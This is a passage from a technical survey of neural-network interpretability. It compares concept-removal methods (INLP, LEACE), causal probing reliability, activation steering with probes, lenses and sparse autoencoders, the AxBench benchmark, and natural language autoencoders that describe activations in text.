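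| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
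| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could easily find the starts and ends of phrases, but removing that information did no harm. Probe accuracy was lowest for grammatical relations, and removing them did the most damage. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage was close to zero (magnitude about 0.09, p = 0.87). With only six properties, the test could have detected only a very strong relationship, but the phrase-boundary result alone shows that an accurate probe doesn't imply that the network uses the property at that layer.

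The results for parts of speech are more convincing than the result for grammatical relations. For grammatical relations, 738 directions were removed from activations with only 768 entries, which leaves almost nothing, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful. When Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment with the words hidden, as they are in BERT's training, both kinds of removal left 4.7% accuracy, which by their own rule is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. For coarse parts of speech, removal lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%.

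To check whether they had also removed more than the intended property, they added the correct label back to each activation as a separate vector and retrained the final word-prediction step. With words visible, accuracy recovered to 92.7% for fine parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so in the second case the procedure had also removed something else. This check can understate how much else was removed, because retraining with the added labels improves accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing has been removed.

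### How removal can damage a network that never used the concept

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that a probe can put weight on an unrelated feature even when the concept's own features allow perfect accuracy. For example, suppose the first number in an activation reflects a person's gender and the second reflects their profession. A profession classifier uses only the second number and outputs "lawyer" if it is positive and "teacher" if it is negative.

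| Person | Activation | After removing the probe's direction | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, lawyer | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) |
| Woman, teacher | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (1, −1) |
| Man, teacher | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Man, lawyer | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) |

The sign of the first number identifies gender perfectly. But the usual training methods tend to find the linear boundary that leaves the widest gap between the groups. A boundary based on the first number alone is a distance of 1 from the nearest activations, while one based on the sum of both numbers is 1.41 from all four. The probe therefore gives equal weight to gender and profession.

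Removing the probe's direction produces the third column. The profession classifier's input is now zero for two of the four people, so its predictions for them are no better than chance. Under amnesic probing, this drop in accuracy would count as evidence that the classifier had used gender, although it had not. The second number is now half the difference between the original two numbers, which makes the classifier's output depend on gender. A new probe could still partly predict gender from what remains, so INLP would run a second round and reduce every activation to zero.

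Kumar and colleagues found the same on real data. They trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of a concept, which gave the classifiers no reason to use it, and then applied INLP. One classifier, built on the language model RoBERTa, judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of words such as "no" and "never". Whenever this concept was correlated with contradiction in the data given to INLP, removal eventually reduced the classifier to random guessing. Stopping early did not help, as a test on an artificial dataset with a correlation of 0.8 (the two labels agreed in 80% of examples) showed. When the classifier's accuracy first dropped, it was more sensitive to the concept than before, and editing the concept in a sentence changed its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

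The random-direction control would not detect this error, because random directions seldom coincide with the profession feature. Adding the correct label back is a better safeguard, since knowing someone's gender would not restore lost information about their profession. Kumar and colleagues propose testing the removal method itself by applying it to a classifier known not to use the concept, and rejecting the method if the classifier starts to use it.

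### Removing a concept in one step

*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the series of probes with a formula. If z is the label, c = Cov(x, z) is the covariance of each entry of the activation with the label, and μ is the average activation, the formula for a yes/no concept comes to

x′ = x − c · [w · (x − μ)] / (w · c), with w = Cov(x)⁻¹c

In the example, with z = 1 for women and −1 for men, c is (2, 0) and w is proportional to (1, 1). LEACE measures gender with the same sum as the probe did, but subtracts the result only from the first number. It thus measures with the filter and subtracts along the pattern of the previous section, whereas INLP uses the filter for both steps. The last column of the table shows that the professions are intact and the women's activations are now the same as the men's.

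After LEACE, no entry of the activation has any covariance with the label, so for a yes/no concept the two groups have equal average activations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes the resulting property, linear guardedness, and notes that LEACE achieves it with the smallest average squared change of any linear edit with a constant shift. For a yes/no concept, LEACE removes at most one direction (after a rescaling that makes the entries uncorrelated). INLP removed 36 directions to delete BERT's information about where phrases start.

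Equal averages prevent a linear classifier from doing better than a constant guess on the usual training losses, but a later, nonlinear layer might still recover the concept. The averages may also match overall but differ within each profession, which is why *Erasing the Wrong Thing* distinguishes global erasure from erasure within each class of a task. In the example, gender and profession were uncorrelated. If most of the women had been lawyers, c would have had a second nonzero entry, and LEACE would have changed the profession number too. A variant called SPLINCE preserves the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label, but this requires knowing in advance which label to protect.

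Some evidence suggests that directions chosen for removal are closer to what a network uses than ordinary probe directions are. Fabien, writing for the auditing organisation SaferAI, ran GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, on pairs such as "her favorite color is" and "his favorite color is", and swapped only the component along a supposed gender direction. With ordinary probe directions, the swap mostly failed to transfer the difference between the two prompts' outputs. It worked relatively well with a direction from RLACE, a method that *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes as a game between a linear predictor trained to recover the concept and a projection trained to prevent this. Directions that Fabien trained to make the swap succeed did slightly better still. But a later note reports that these directions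 did much worse on automatically generated data, where LEACE and removal of the mean difference still worked reasonably well, and that removing the gender direction did not consistently reduce bias on benchmarks.

### How complete and how selective removal is

Testing whether a network uses a concept requires an edit that changes all of that concept and nothing else. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call these requirements completeness and selectivity. Their selectivity is different from Hewitt and Liang's. They measure both with validation probes, trained on separate data in which the target concept and a non-target property are independent.

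They tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", where the missing verb must agree with "boy" and not with "keys". An edit that turns the subject from singular to plural is complete to the extent that the validation probe now predicts "plural". After a perfect removal, the probe should be undecided, so if it gives "plural" the probability p, completeness is 1 − 2|p − 0.5|. Selectivity is high if a second probe, for the number of "keys", gives the same answer before and after. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, which is low if either of them is low. These are the results for BERT's last layer:

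| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Uses INLP's probes to push the activation to the other value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes the activation to fool a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

A completeness of 0.33 means that after removal the validation probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. Every method lost selectivity as Canby and colleagues made it stronger. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes the same trade-off more generally, saying that more powerful interventions may be more complete but also do more collateral damage. In layers 1 to 9, the methods based on nonlinear probes were more reliable than AlterRep, so the ranking at the last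 layer does not hold in every layer.

The removal methods may score poorly because information about number remains in the activations. But AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP and scores 1.00, and Canby and colleagues suspect that the problem is the idea of removal itself. Every English subject is singular or plural, so no sentence would produce an activation in which number is absent, and the validation probes were never trained on one. Their confident predictions may just be errors on unfamiliar input. Removal would still be a flawed test of whether BERT uses number, because BERT's later computation would run on the same unfamiliar input.

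Canby and colleagues also reply to the criticism by Kumar and colleagues, arguing that earlier studies tested only linear removal and checked only whether a model could be retrained to use the concept. The first point is fair, and swapping one value of a concept for another does avoid some of the problems of removal. The second point does not apply to the main INLP experiments of Kumar and colleagues, which kept the task classifier fixed.

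More recently, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, applied the same measures to a larger model, Llama-3-8B, and to the much smaller Pythia-70M. On Wikipedia sentences with singular and plural subjects, AlterRep's reliability was 0.77 on Llama and 0.49 on Pythia, where its selectivity fell to 0.32. A new method that needs no probe had a reliability of 0.87 on Llama and 0.89 on Pythia. It moves the activation in whichever direction raises the score of one word, such as "are", relative to another, such as "is". On one set of grammatical tests with Llama, however, it scored 0.63, while FGSM scored 0.96. Because the method gets its direction from the output words, at the last layer it changes their odds by construction, so its success is weak evidence of how the model normally represents number. The paper did not test any removal methods.

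All these scores depend on probes, and an edit can change a probe's answer without having the same effect on the model's output. A concept basis can therefore have a completeness score near 1 and still give weak control of the model's behaviour. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, gave language models statements from a personality questionnaire and asked which of five traits each one described. They then set neurons selective for one trait to high values and neurons selective for another to low values. This moved a probe's answer to the intended trait in up to about 80% of cases, but the model's own answer in at most about 50%, and it sometimes moved the answer to a third trait.

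### The replacement value and the response of later layers

Ablation always puts some value in place of the original, and the choice can decide the result. Zero ablation sets a component to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs, and resampling gives it the value from another, randomly chosen input. Suppose a component is 9 in English text and 11 in French text, with both equally common. The table shows the output for three possible versions of the later layers:

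| What the later layers compute | Normal output | Set to 0 | Set to the mean, 10 | Resampled, 9 or 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the value is above 5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared distance of the value from 10 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| The value minus 10 | −1 or 1 | −10 | 0 | −1 or 1, wrong half the time |

Only the third version uses the difference between English and French. Zero ablation changes the output of all three, because 0 is far outside the normal range. Mean ablation gives the right result for the first version but not the second, because the value 10 never occurs in real text either. Resampling gives the right result for all three. However, it can put a French value into an activation that is otherwise English, a combination the network may never have processed. It also measures a different kind of damage. In the third version, mean ablation removes the network's information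 about the language, while a resampled value indicates the wrong language half the time.

INLP is a form of zero ablation, because its projection sets the component along each probe direction to 0. Part of the damage in an amnesic probing experiment may therefore come from shifting the average activation. The random-direction control also shifts the average, but not necessarily by as much. LEACE leaves the average unchanged, because it subtracts only deviations from the average, μ. Fabien's ablations on GPT-J replaced the component along the gender direction with its median.

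The opposite error can happen when the network uses a component but later layers compensate for its removal, so the output doesn't change. Suppose a component a is normally 1, a later component adds 1 − a, and the output is the sum of the two. Normally a supplies the whole output, 1 + 0 = 1. Ablating a sets it to 0, but the later component then rises to 1, and the output is still 0 + 1 = 1. Holding the later component at 0 during the ablation would reveal a's contribution, because the output would fall to 0.

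Compensation probably does not explain why removing phrase boundaries from BERT was harmless. Elazar and colleagues removed them after the last layer, when only the final word prediction remained. The experiment therefore does not show whether earlier layers use phrase boundaries, and they suggest that BERT may already have used them there.

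## Decoders that turn an edited concept back into an activation

Removing a concept requires only its direction, but setting it to a new value also requires a decoder, which most methods for reading activations lack. Bhalla and colleagues built the missing decoders so they could make the same edit with several methods and compare the resulting text.

### Where each decoder comes from

The logit lens applies the model's final output map to an earlier activation x. If we omit a normalisation step, this is z = Ux, where each row of the matrix U is the unembedding vector γ(y) of one token. Each concept value in z is therefore the score of one token, so nobody has to label it. For example, the value for "yoga" is the score "yoga" would get as the next word if the remaining layers left the activation unchanged.

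In GPT-2 small, U turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, so it has no ordinary inverse, and most sets of 50,257 scores correspond to no activation. Bhalla and colleagues use a pseudoinverse. Its standard form, U⁺ = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ, returns the activation whose scores come closest to the requested ones in total squared error.

Suppose an activation has two entries and the vocabulary has three tokens: "yoga" with the unembedding vector (1, 0), "tea" with (0, 1) and "class" with (1, 1). The activation (1, 2) gives them scores of 1, 2 and 3. An edit then raises the score of "yoga" to 4 and leaves the others unchanged. No activation has the scores 4, 2 and 3, because the score of "class" always equals the sum of the other two. The pseudoinverse returns the activation (3, 1), which has scores of 3, 1 and 4. The score of "yoga" rises by 2 instead of 3, the score of "tea" falls by 1, and "class" still has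 the highest score.

In general, adding δ to the score of token y makes the decoder move the activation by δ(UᵀU)⁻¹γ(y). If the unembedding vectors average to zero, UᵀU is their covariance matrix times the number of tokens, so this direction is proportional to Cov(γ)⁻¹γ(y). Park, Choe and Veitch used the same formula to turn a concept's unembedding direction into a writing direction. In practice, the two methods agree only approximately. Directions that hardly affect the scores make the inverse unstable, so Bhalla and colleagues use a low-rank version that drops them, whereas Cov(γ)⁻¹ would enlarge them the most.

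The tuned lens first applies a learned linear map to the activation, to make up for the layers that the logit lens skips. Its decoder is the pseudoinverse of the two maps combined. (The Jacobian lens, a later relative, takes its map from the way the remaining layers respond to small changes.)

For a probe, Bhalla and colleagues add a multiple of its weights w to the activation. This is the same method with only one concept, since the pseudoinverse of a single row w is w/(w · w). Unlike the probe's decoder, the lens decoder is also meant to keep tens of thousands of other scores near their old values.

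A sparse autoencoder learns its decoder during training. Each feature has its own column in W_dec, and editing the feature adds a multiple of that column to the activation. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) applies the distinction between filters and patterns here, so it uses the decoder's vectors as the features, not the encoder's weights.

### One edit from start to finish

Suppose an activation has three numbers, (6, 3, 2), and a small autoencoder has a "travel" feature with the decoder vector (2, 1, 0) and a "yoga" feature with the decoder vector (0, 1, 0). The prompt is about a holiday, and a researcher wants the model to mention yoga. Bhalla and colleagues set the chosen feature to a multiple of the largest value present, because a fixed number could be too large for one prompt and too small for another. This example uses a multiple of 2.

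| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Encode | travel = 3, yoga = 0 |
| Change yoga to twice the largest value | travel = 3, yoga = 6 |
| Decode | (6, 9, 0) |
| Decode and add the missing part back | (6, 9, 2) |

The remaining layers then continue from the new activation and produce a next token, and the same edit applies at the following position.

The second number rose from 3 to 9, as intended. The third fell from 2 to 0 because neither feature can represent it. If later layers use the third number, the output will change for a reason that has nothing to do with yoga. With a linear decoder, the total change splits into two parts:

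x̂′ − x = (x̂ − x) + W_dec(z′ − z)

The first part is the reconstruction error, which is there even if nobody edits anything, and the second is the edit.

Bhalla and colleagues measured the first part as the length of x̂ − x divided by the length of x. On Gemma 2 2B, the error was 0.38 for the sparse autoencoder and 0.52 for the logit lens. On Llama 2 7B, the logit lens had an error of only 0.00005. The autoencoder for GPT-2 small had an error of 1.64, which is worse than the error of 1 that would come from replacing the activation with zeros. Yet the text the models generated from reconstructed activations was generally about as coherent as usual. Later layers must be insensitive to much of the error, so its size alone doesn't reliably predict how much it harms the output.

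Results are hard to compare across studies because the studies treat reconstruction error differently. Bhalla and colleagues do not correct for it, so even the weakest edit through an autoencoder moves the activation a long way. Jørgensen and Hansen add back the part of the activation that the reconstruction misses.

### Ten topics, four models

The 2024 comparison by Bhalla and colleagues was the first systematic test of these methods as tools for control. They chose ten topics that are easy to spot in a text, such as yoga, coffee, snow and San Francisco, and wrote 210 open-ended prompts that could lead to any of them, such as the start of a sentence about a favourite museum. They tested the methods on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and counted an edit as successful if the topic word appeared in the next 30 tokens. Another language model scored each text for coherence,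 and its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on which model wrote the text.

The probes classified their training and test sentences with 100% accuracy for every topic and model, but they worked poorly as steering vectors. They needed much larger edits than the lenses to bring up the topic, and edits that large often made the text collapse into repetition. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to incidental correlations in the 200 sentence pairs used to train the probes. The difference in means, computed from the same pairs, had similar problems and pointed in a similar direction.

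The two lenses had the best trade-off. Among texts within one point of the model's normal coherence, the topic appeared about 50% of the time with the logit lens and 60% with the tuned lens. Simply asking the model to talk about the topic still worked better than any edit. (GPT-2 small was left out of this last comparison because it can't follow instructions.)

The test suited the lenses unusually well because each topic was a word or short name, success meant that this word appeared, and a lens decoder is built to raise the score of a chosen word. Results were less favorable for the broader concepts of religion, gendered language and French. For religion and gendered language, the experimenters had to pick ten tokens by hand, such as "Christ" and "holy". They could not use the logit lens for French because no small set of tokens represents a language. No method was consistently good on these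 three concepts, and one steered model wrote that the piano is "a Christian Muslim". Prompting generally did better than the other methods, most clearly for French.

The labels on sparse autoencoder features were unreliable. A feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes represented beans, and increasing it made the model mention coffee only some of the time. The autoencoder edits were also nearly perpendicular to the lens edits for the same topic, even when both succeeded, so a successful edit does not show that its direction is the one the model uses. Bhalla and colleagues suspected that autoencoders and probes are biased towards the text the model has already processed, while the lenses are biased towards the token it will output next.

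### AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) is a larger benchmark that tests both detection and steering. It uses 500 concept descriptions for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a public site where a language model has labelled autoencoder features based on the texts that activate them. GPT-4o mini wrote texts containing each concept. The test set also includes harder negative examples, which use a related word in a different sense.

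The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it. For steering, a language model rates each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, whether it follows the instruction and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent and helpful reply that never mentions the concept gets 0. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and tested it on the other half. These are the averages over the four layers:

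| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature that detects best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |

The first two rows differ by 0.002 in detection, but the difference in means steers more than twice as well as the probe. Both steer badly in absolute terms. We would expect the difference in means to steer better if the probe's weights are a filter and the difference in means is closer to a pattern.

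The two autoencoder rows come from the same dictionaries. Choosing the feature that best detects the concept in labelled examples, instead of relying on the Neuronpedia label, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. If poor labels had been the only problem, a feature that detects the concept so much better should also have improved steering.

High detection scores are also less impressive because a classifier that only counts words, with no access to the model's activations, scored 0.914. This suggests that the vocabulary of the generated texts revealed the concepts.

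ReFT-r1, introduced by Wu and colleagues, did well on both tests with one direction per concept. During training, it measures how strongly the activations point along that direction, adds a proportional amount of it to them, and adjusts the direction to make replies containing the concept more likely. Its training objective therefore includes the network's output, unlike that of a probe or an autoencoder. It outscored the other steering vectors, but on the 9B model it scored only 0.630 and 0.401 at the two layers, against about 1.07 for prompting.

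### Features that respond to a concept and features that produce it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench steered with the wrong features. Neuronpedia's labels describe the inputs that activate a feature, but steering needs a feature that promotes the concept in the output. Arad et al. score each feature on both its input and output behavior.

Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest when applied to the feature's decoder vector. These are the words the feature would promote if it acted directly on the output. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. To get the output score, Arad and colleagues run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turn the feature up strongly. They then take the best-ranked token on the list, with rank r and probability p,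 and compute

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the edit minus P without it. It takes only one or two runs of the model and no examples of the concept.

A feature from layer 8 of Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Turning it up moderately does nothing useful, and turning it up further makes the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". A feature from layer 22, whose top tokens are forms of "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up makes the model continue a sentence about seeing a girl in a crowd with a remark about her messy hair.

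Few of the sampled features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, most had high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern was reversed. Features in the middle layers scored low on both, perhaps because they perform intermediate computations that don't correspond to single input or output tokens. The few features that scored high on both tended to produce associated words. For example, a feature for "contact" repeatedly produced "lenses".

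On the AxBench concepts for Gemma 2 9B, Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. Compared with their own run without selection, this raised the steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (86%) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (21%). They describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare their results with the scores AxBench reported, 0.191 and 0.140. Their run without selection scored higher than AxBench's, possibly because they drew different instructions or because the judge is unstable.

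The average for the selected features also covers fewer concepts, because it leaves out any concept whose feature fails the test, while the scores for LoRA and ReFT-r1 include all 500. The result shows that one can predict which autoencoder features will steer well, but not that an autoencoder has a good steering feature for every concept someone might need. The output score also relies on lists of words, so a feature that made a model more deceptive without favouring particular words could fail the test.

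Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, apply the same idea to feature labels. Usually, a language model writes a feature's description from the texts that activate the feature. They added one method that gives the language model the tokens that the logit lens assigns to the feature, and another that gives it the tokens whose scores change most when the feature is turned up in the running network.

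They then tested how well every description fit the feature's input and output. In the input test, a language model writes some sentences that should activate the feature according to the description and some that should not, and the description passes if the first group activates the feature more. In the output test, a judge reads three sets of texts, each written with a different feature turned up, and picks the set that fits the description. On one group of Gemma 2 features, descriptions based on activating texts passed the output test 49% of the time, and those based on promoted tokens passed 55 to 57% of the time. Guessing would give 33%. Descriptions based on activating texts usually did better on the input test.

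Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best results on both tests. Combining them can also reveal a meaning that neither suggests alone. One feature responds to sentences about business competition and promotes the word "war", so it seems to stand for expressions like "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who labeled the feature only from its inputs would expect amplifying it to produce more talk of business.

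### Results from 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen got much better steering from sparse autoencoders with labels based on inputs. They collected posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and matched features of Gemma 2 9B to users' tags, such as "baseball". A feature matched a tag if the share of a post's tokens that activated the feature predicted the tag well. They kept the 50 best matches per site and chose a separate steering strength for each. For several sites, steering then scored about as well as LoRA does on AxBench, which is roughly 0.6 for this model, though prompting was still better.

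Their procedure filtered features by Arad and colleagues' output score, but leaving out this filter made only a modest difference. This fits poorly with the view that a feature's effects are hard to predict from its inputs. It may be because the two studies looked at different kinds of input. Arad and colleagues' input score is high for features that respond to particular tokens, while a Stack Exchange tag describes the subject of a whole post. A feature that tracks the subject may influence what the model writes next. The tags also made the task easier, since prompting improved with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen still call steering with features a form of "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for products.

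Scores used to select features can be misleading. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) took the features with the largest coefficients for each of several tasks, then turned each feature slightly up and down to measure its effect. The coefficients, which were computed from activations without any intervention, were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the measured effects. They had the wrong sign in 21 to 50% of cases, depending on the setting.

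Prompting has lost some of its lead over methods that are not tied to an autoencoder. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, asked what a steering prompt does to the activations. They fed a model the same reply with and without the prompt in front of it and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their replacement computes

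x′ = x + α · ReLU(w · x + b) · v

Here w sets the size of the push for each token based on its activation, v is the direction of the push, and α sets the overall strength. Training fits w, b and v together, either to reproduce the activations that the prompt caused or to make the prompted reply more likely. The method beat earlier forms of activation steering on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench. Prompting has to work first, because the training examples are replies to successful prompts.

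The fine-tuning baselines have also risen. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), a trained "shift adapter" reached a steering score of 0.867 on the 500 concepts for Gemma 2 2B, close to LoRA's 0.914. In the original 2025 benchmark, LoRA scored only about 0.64 on that model. The new experiment picked the best of several training rates by steering score, which may account for much of the rise. An autoencoder that matches LoRA's 2025 score may therefore still be well below what fine-tuning can achieve.

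### A decoder that reads sentences

Every decoder described so far takes a list of numbers, one for each concept in a fixed dictionary. A natural language autoencoder's decoder takes ordinary text instead. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, after their company, Anthropic, had used it in audits of new models.

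The encoder, called the verbalizer, is a copy of the model under study. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation x takes the place of one token's embedding in that prompt. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs, t. The decoder, called the reconstructor, is a copy of the model's layers up to the one that x came from. It reads t, without seeing x or the original text, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into a guess, R(t). Training minimises the average squared error

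L = E ‖x − R(t)‖²

with all activations scaled to length 1. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/E‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

The loss does not require t to be readable, and some early runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise many text snippets. The verbalizer learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This stage alone explains about 30 to 40% of the variance. They then train the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, giving its descriptions a higher reward the closer the reconstructor comes to x, and train the reconstructor on the same descriptions.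 A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to its earlier style. The finished autoencoders for three Claude models explained 60 to 80% of the variance.

The two modules could have learned to pass information through the exact wording of the descriptions rather than their meaning. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning.

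Editing a concept now means editing a sentence. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and it usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's description already mentioned a rabbit. The experimenters changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran the reconstructor on both the old and the new description, and took the difference:

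Δ = R(t_edited) − R(t_original)

They added this vector to the activation at the line break, scaled to a chosen fraction of the activation's length. When the added vector was large enough, no lines ended in "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". The edit worked about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, including one with a bracketed note that the line was meant to be funny.

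Subtracting one reconstruction from the other removes any error they share, much as adding the missing part back to an autoencoder's output does. The experimenters also tried replacing the activation with R(t_edited), rescaled to the original length, which keeps the whole reconstruction error. This had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning. The size of the error and the choice of layer may therefore both matter, but this comparison can't separate their effects.

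The rhyme is also weak evidence that the edit changed a plan, because a vector made from text about mice might simply promote the word "mouse". In a second experiment, a system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and a user asked for an odd number. The model nearly always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description so that even numbers were penalised instead, and the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. The edited words name no particular number, so it is harder to explain this result by a promoted word. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

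### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than names and quotations, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

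In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the claims in descriptions from the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were either unsupported or contradicted by the text the model had read. For example, one passage gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave several other names, including Kristopher Ellis. Yet a language model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

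The figure of 76 to 93% needs careful interpretation because the judge compares claims with the preceding text. It would mark a correct statement that the model is planning to write "rabbit" as unsupported if no rabbit had appeared yet. This does not explain the invented names for a real person.

Lek and colleagues also retrained autoencoders on three open models and found that false claims and badly written passages increased as the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also seen the writing get worse on Claude models, but they found a roughly constant rate of false claims.

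Part of the trouble lies in the loss. If x has length 1 and the reconstructor makes the best possible guess from a description t, the expected squared error is

2 − 2‖μ(t)‖

where μ(t) is the average of all activations that would get that description. Suppose the activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that truthfully says "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the error is 2 with or without the description, and the verbalizer gets no reward for this true and informative statement. An invented name that happens to move the guess closer to x does get a reward.

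Lek and colleagues propose a different task, Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the true statement that the answer is horizontal is enough to identify "right", so it now earns a reward. On three models, this kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in false claims. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new loss still rewards statements for improving prediction, not for being true.

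Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a text contains enough information to identify the activation, and that a text can do so while describing the activation wrongly. Results from a parallel project by Chalnev support this. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but ordinary linear probes were better at classifying what the same activations contained. A reconstructor trained alongside its verbalizer may also learn to decode quirks specific to that verbalizer, which is a reason to score descriptions with an independently trained reconstructor as well, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does.

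The objection applies more to descriptions than to edits. If changing "rewarded" to "penalised" has the predicted effect, that supports that part of the description, even if the verbalizer made up other parts.

### Readers that only answer questions

Other language models read activations without a reconstructor. An activation oracle receives an activation and a question, such as which language the text is in, and answers in words. It learns from examples with known answers, for instance because a system prompt in the original conversation revealed them.

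A researcher can ask an oracle directly about one property, which a verbalizer may not mention in its few paragraphs, but the question can also suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian could guess plausibly without relying on the activation, whereas a verbalizer that mentions Russian does so without that hint. When they trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, gave a made-up answer about memorable brand names. The team used a simple training recipe with a single dataset, so better oracles may be less erratic.

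An oracle isn't trained to turn its answers back into activations. If a researcher changes its answer from "Russian" to "English", the edit doesn't produce an activation to put into the network. To test the answer by intervention, the researcher needs a vector from another source, such as the difference between the mean activations on Russian and English texts.

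## What determines whether a direction changes the output

For some behaviours, but not all, a direction that detects the behaviour also controls it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) studied one behaviour of each kind in the same small model, Gemma 2 2B.

### Code fences and invented countries

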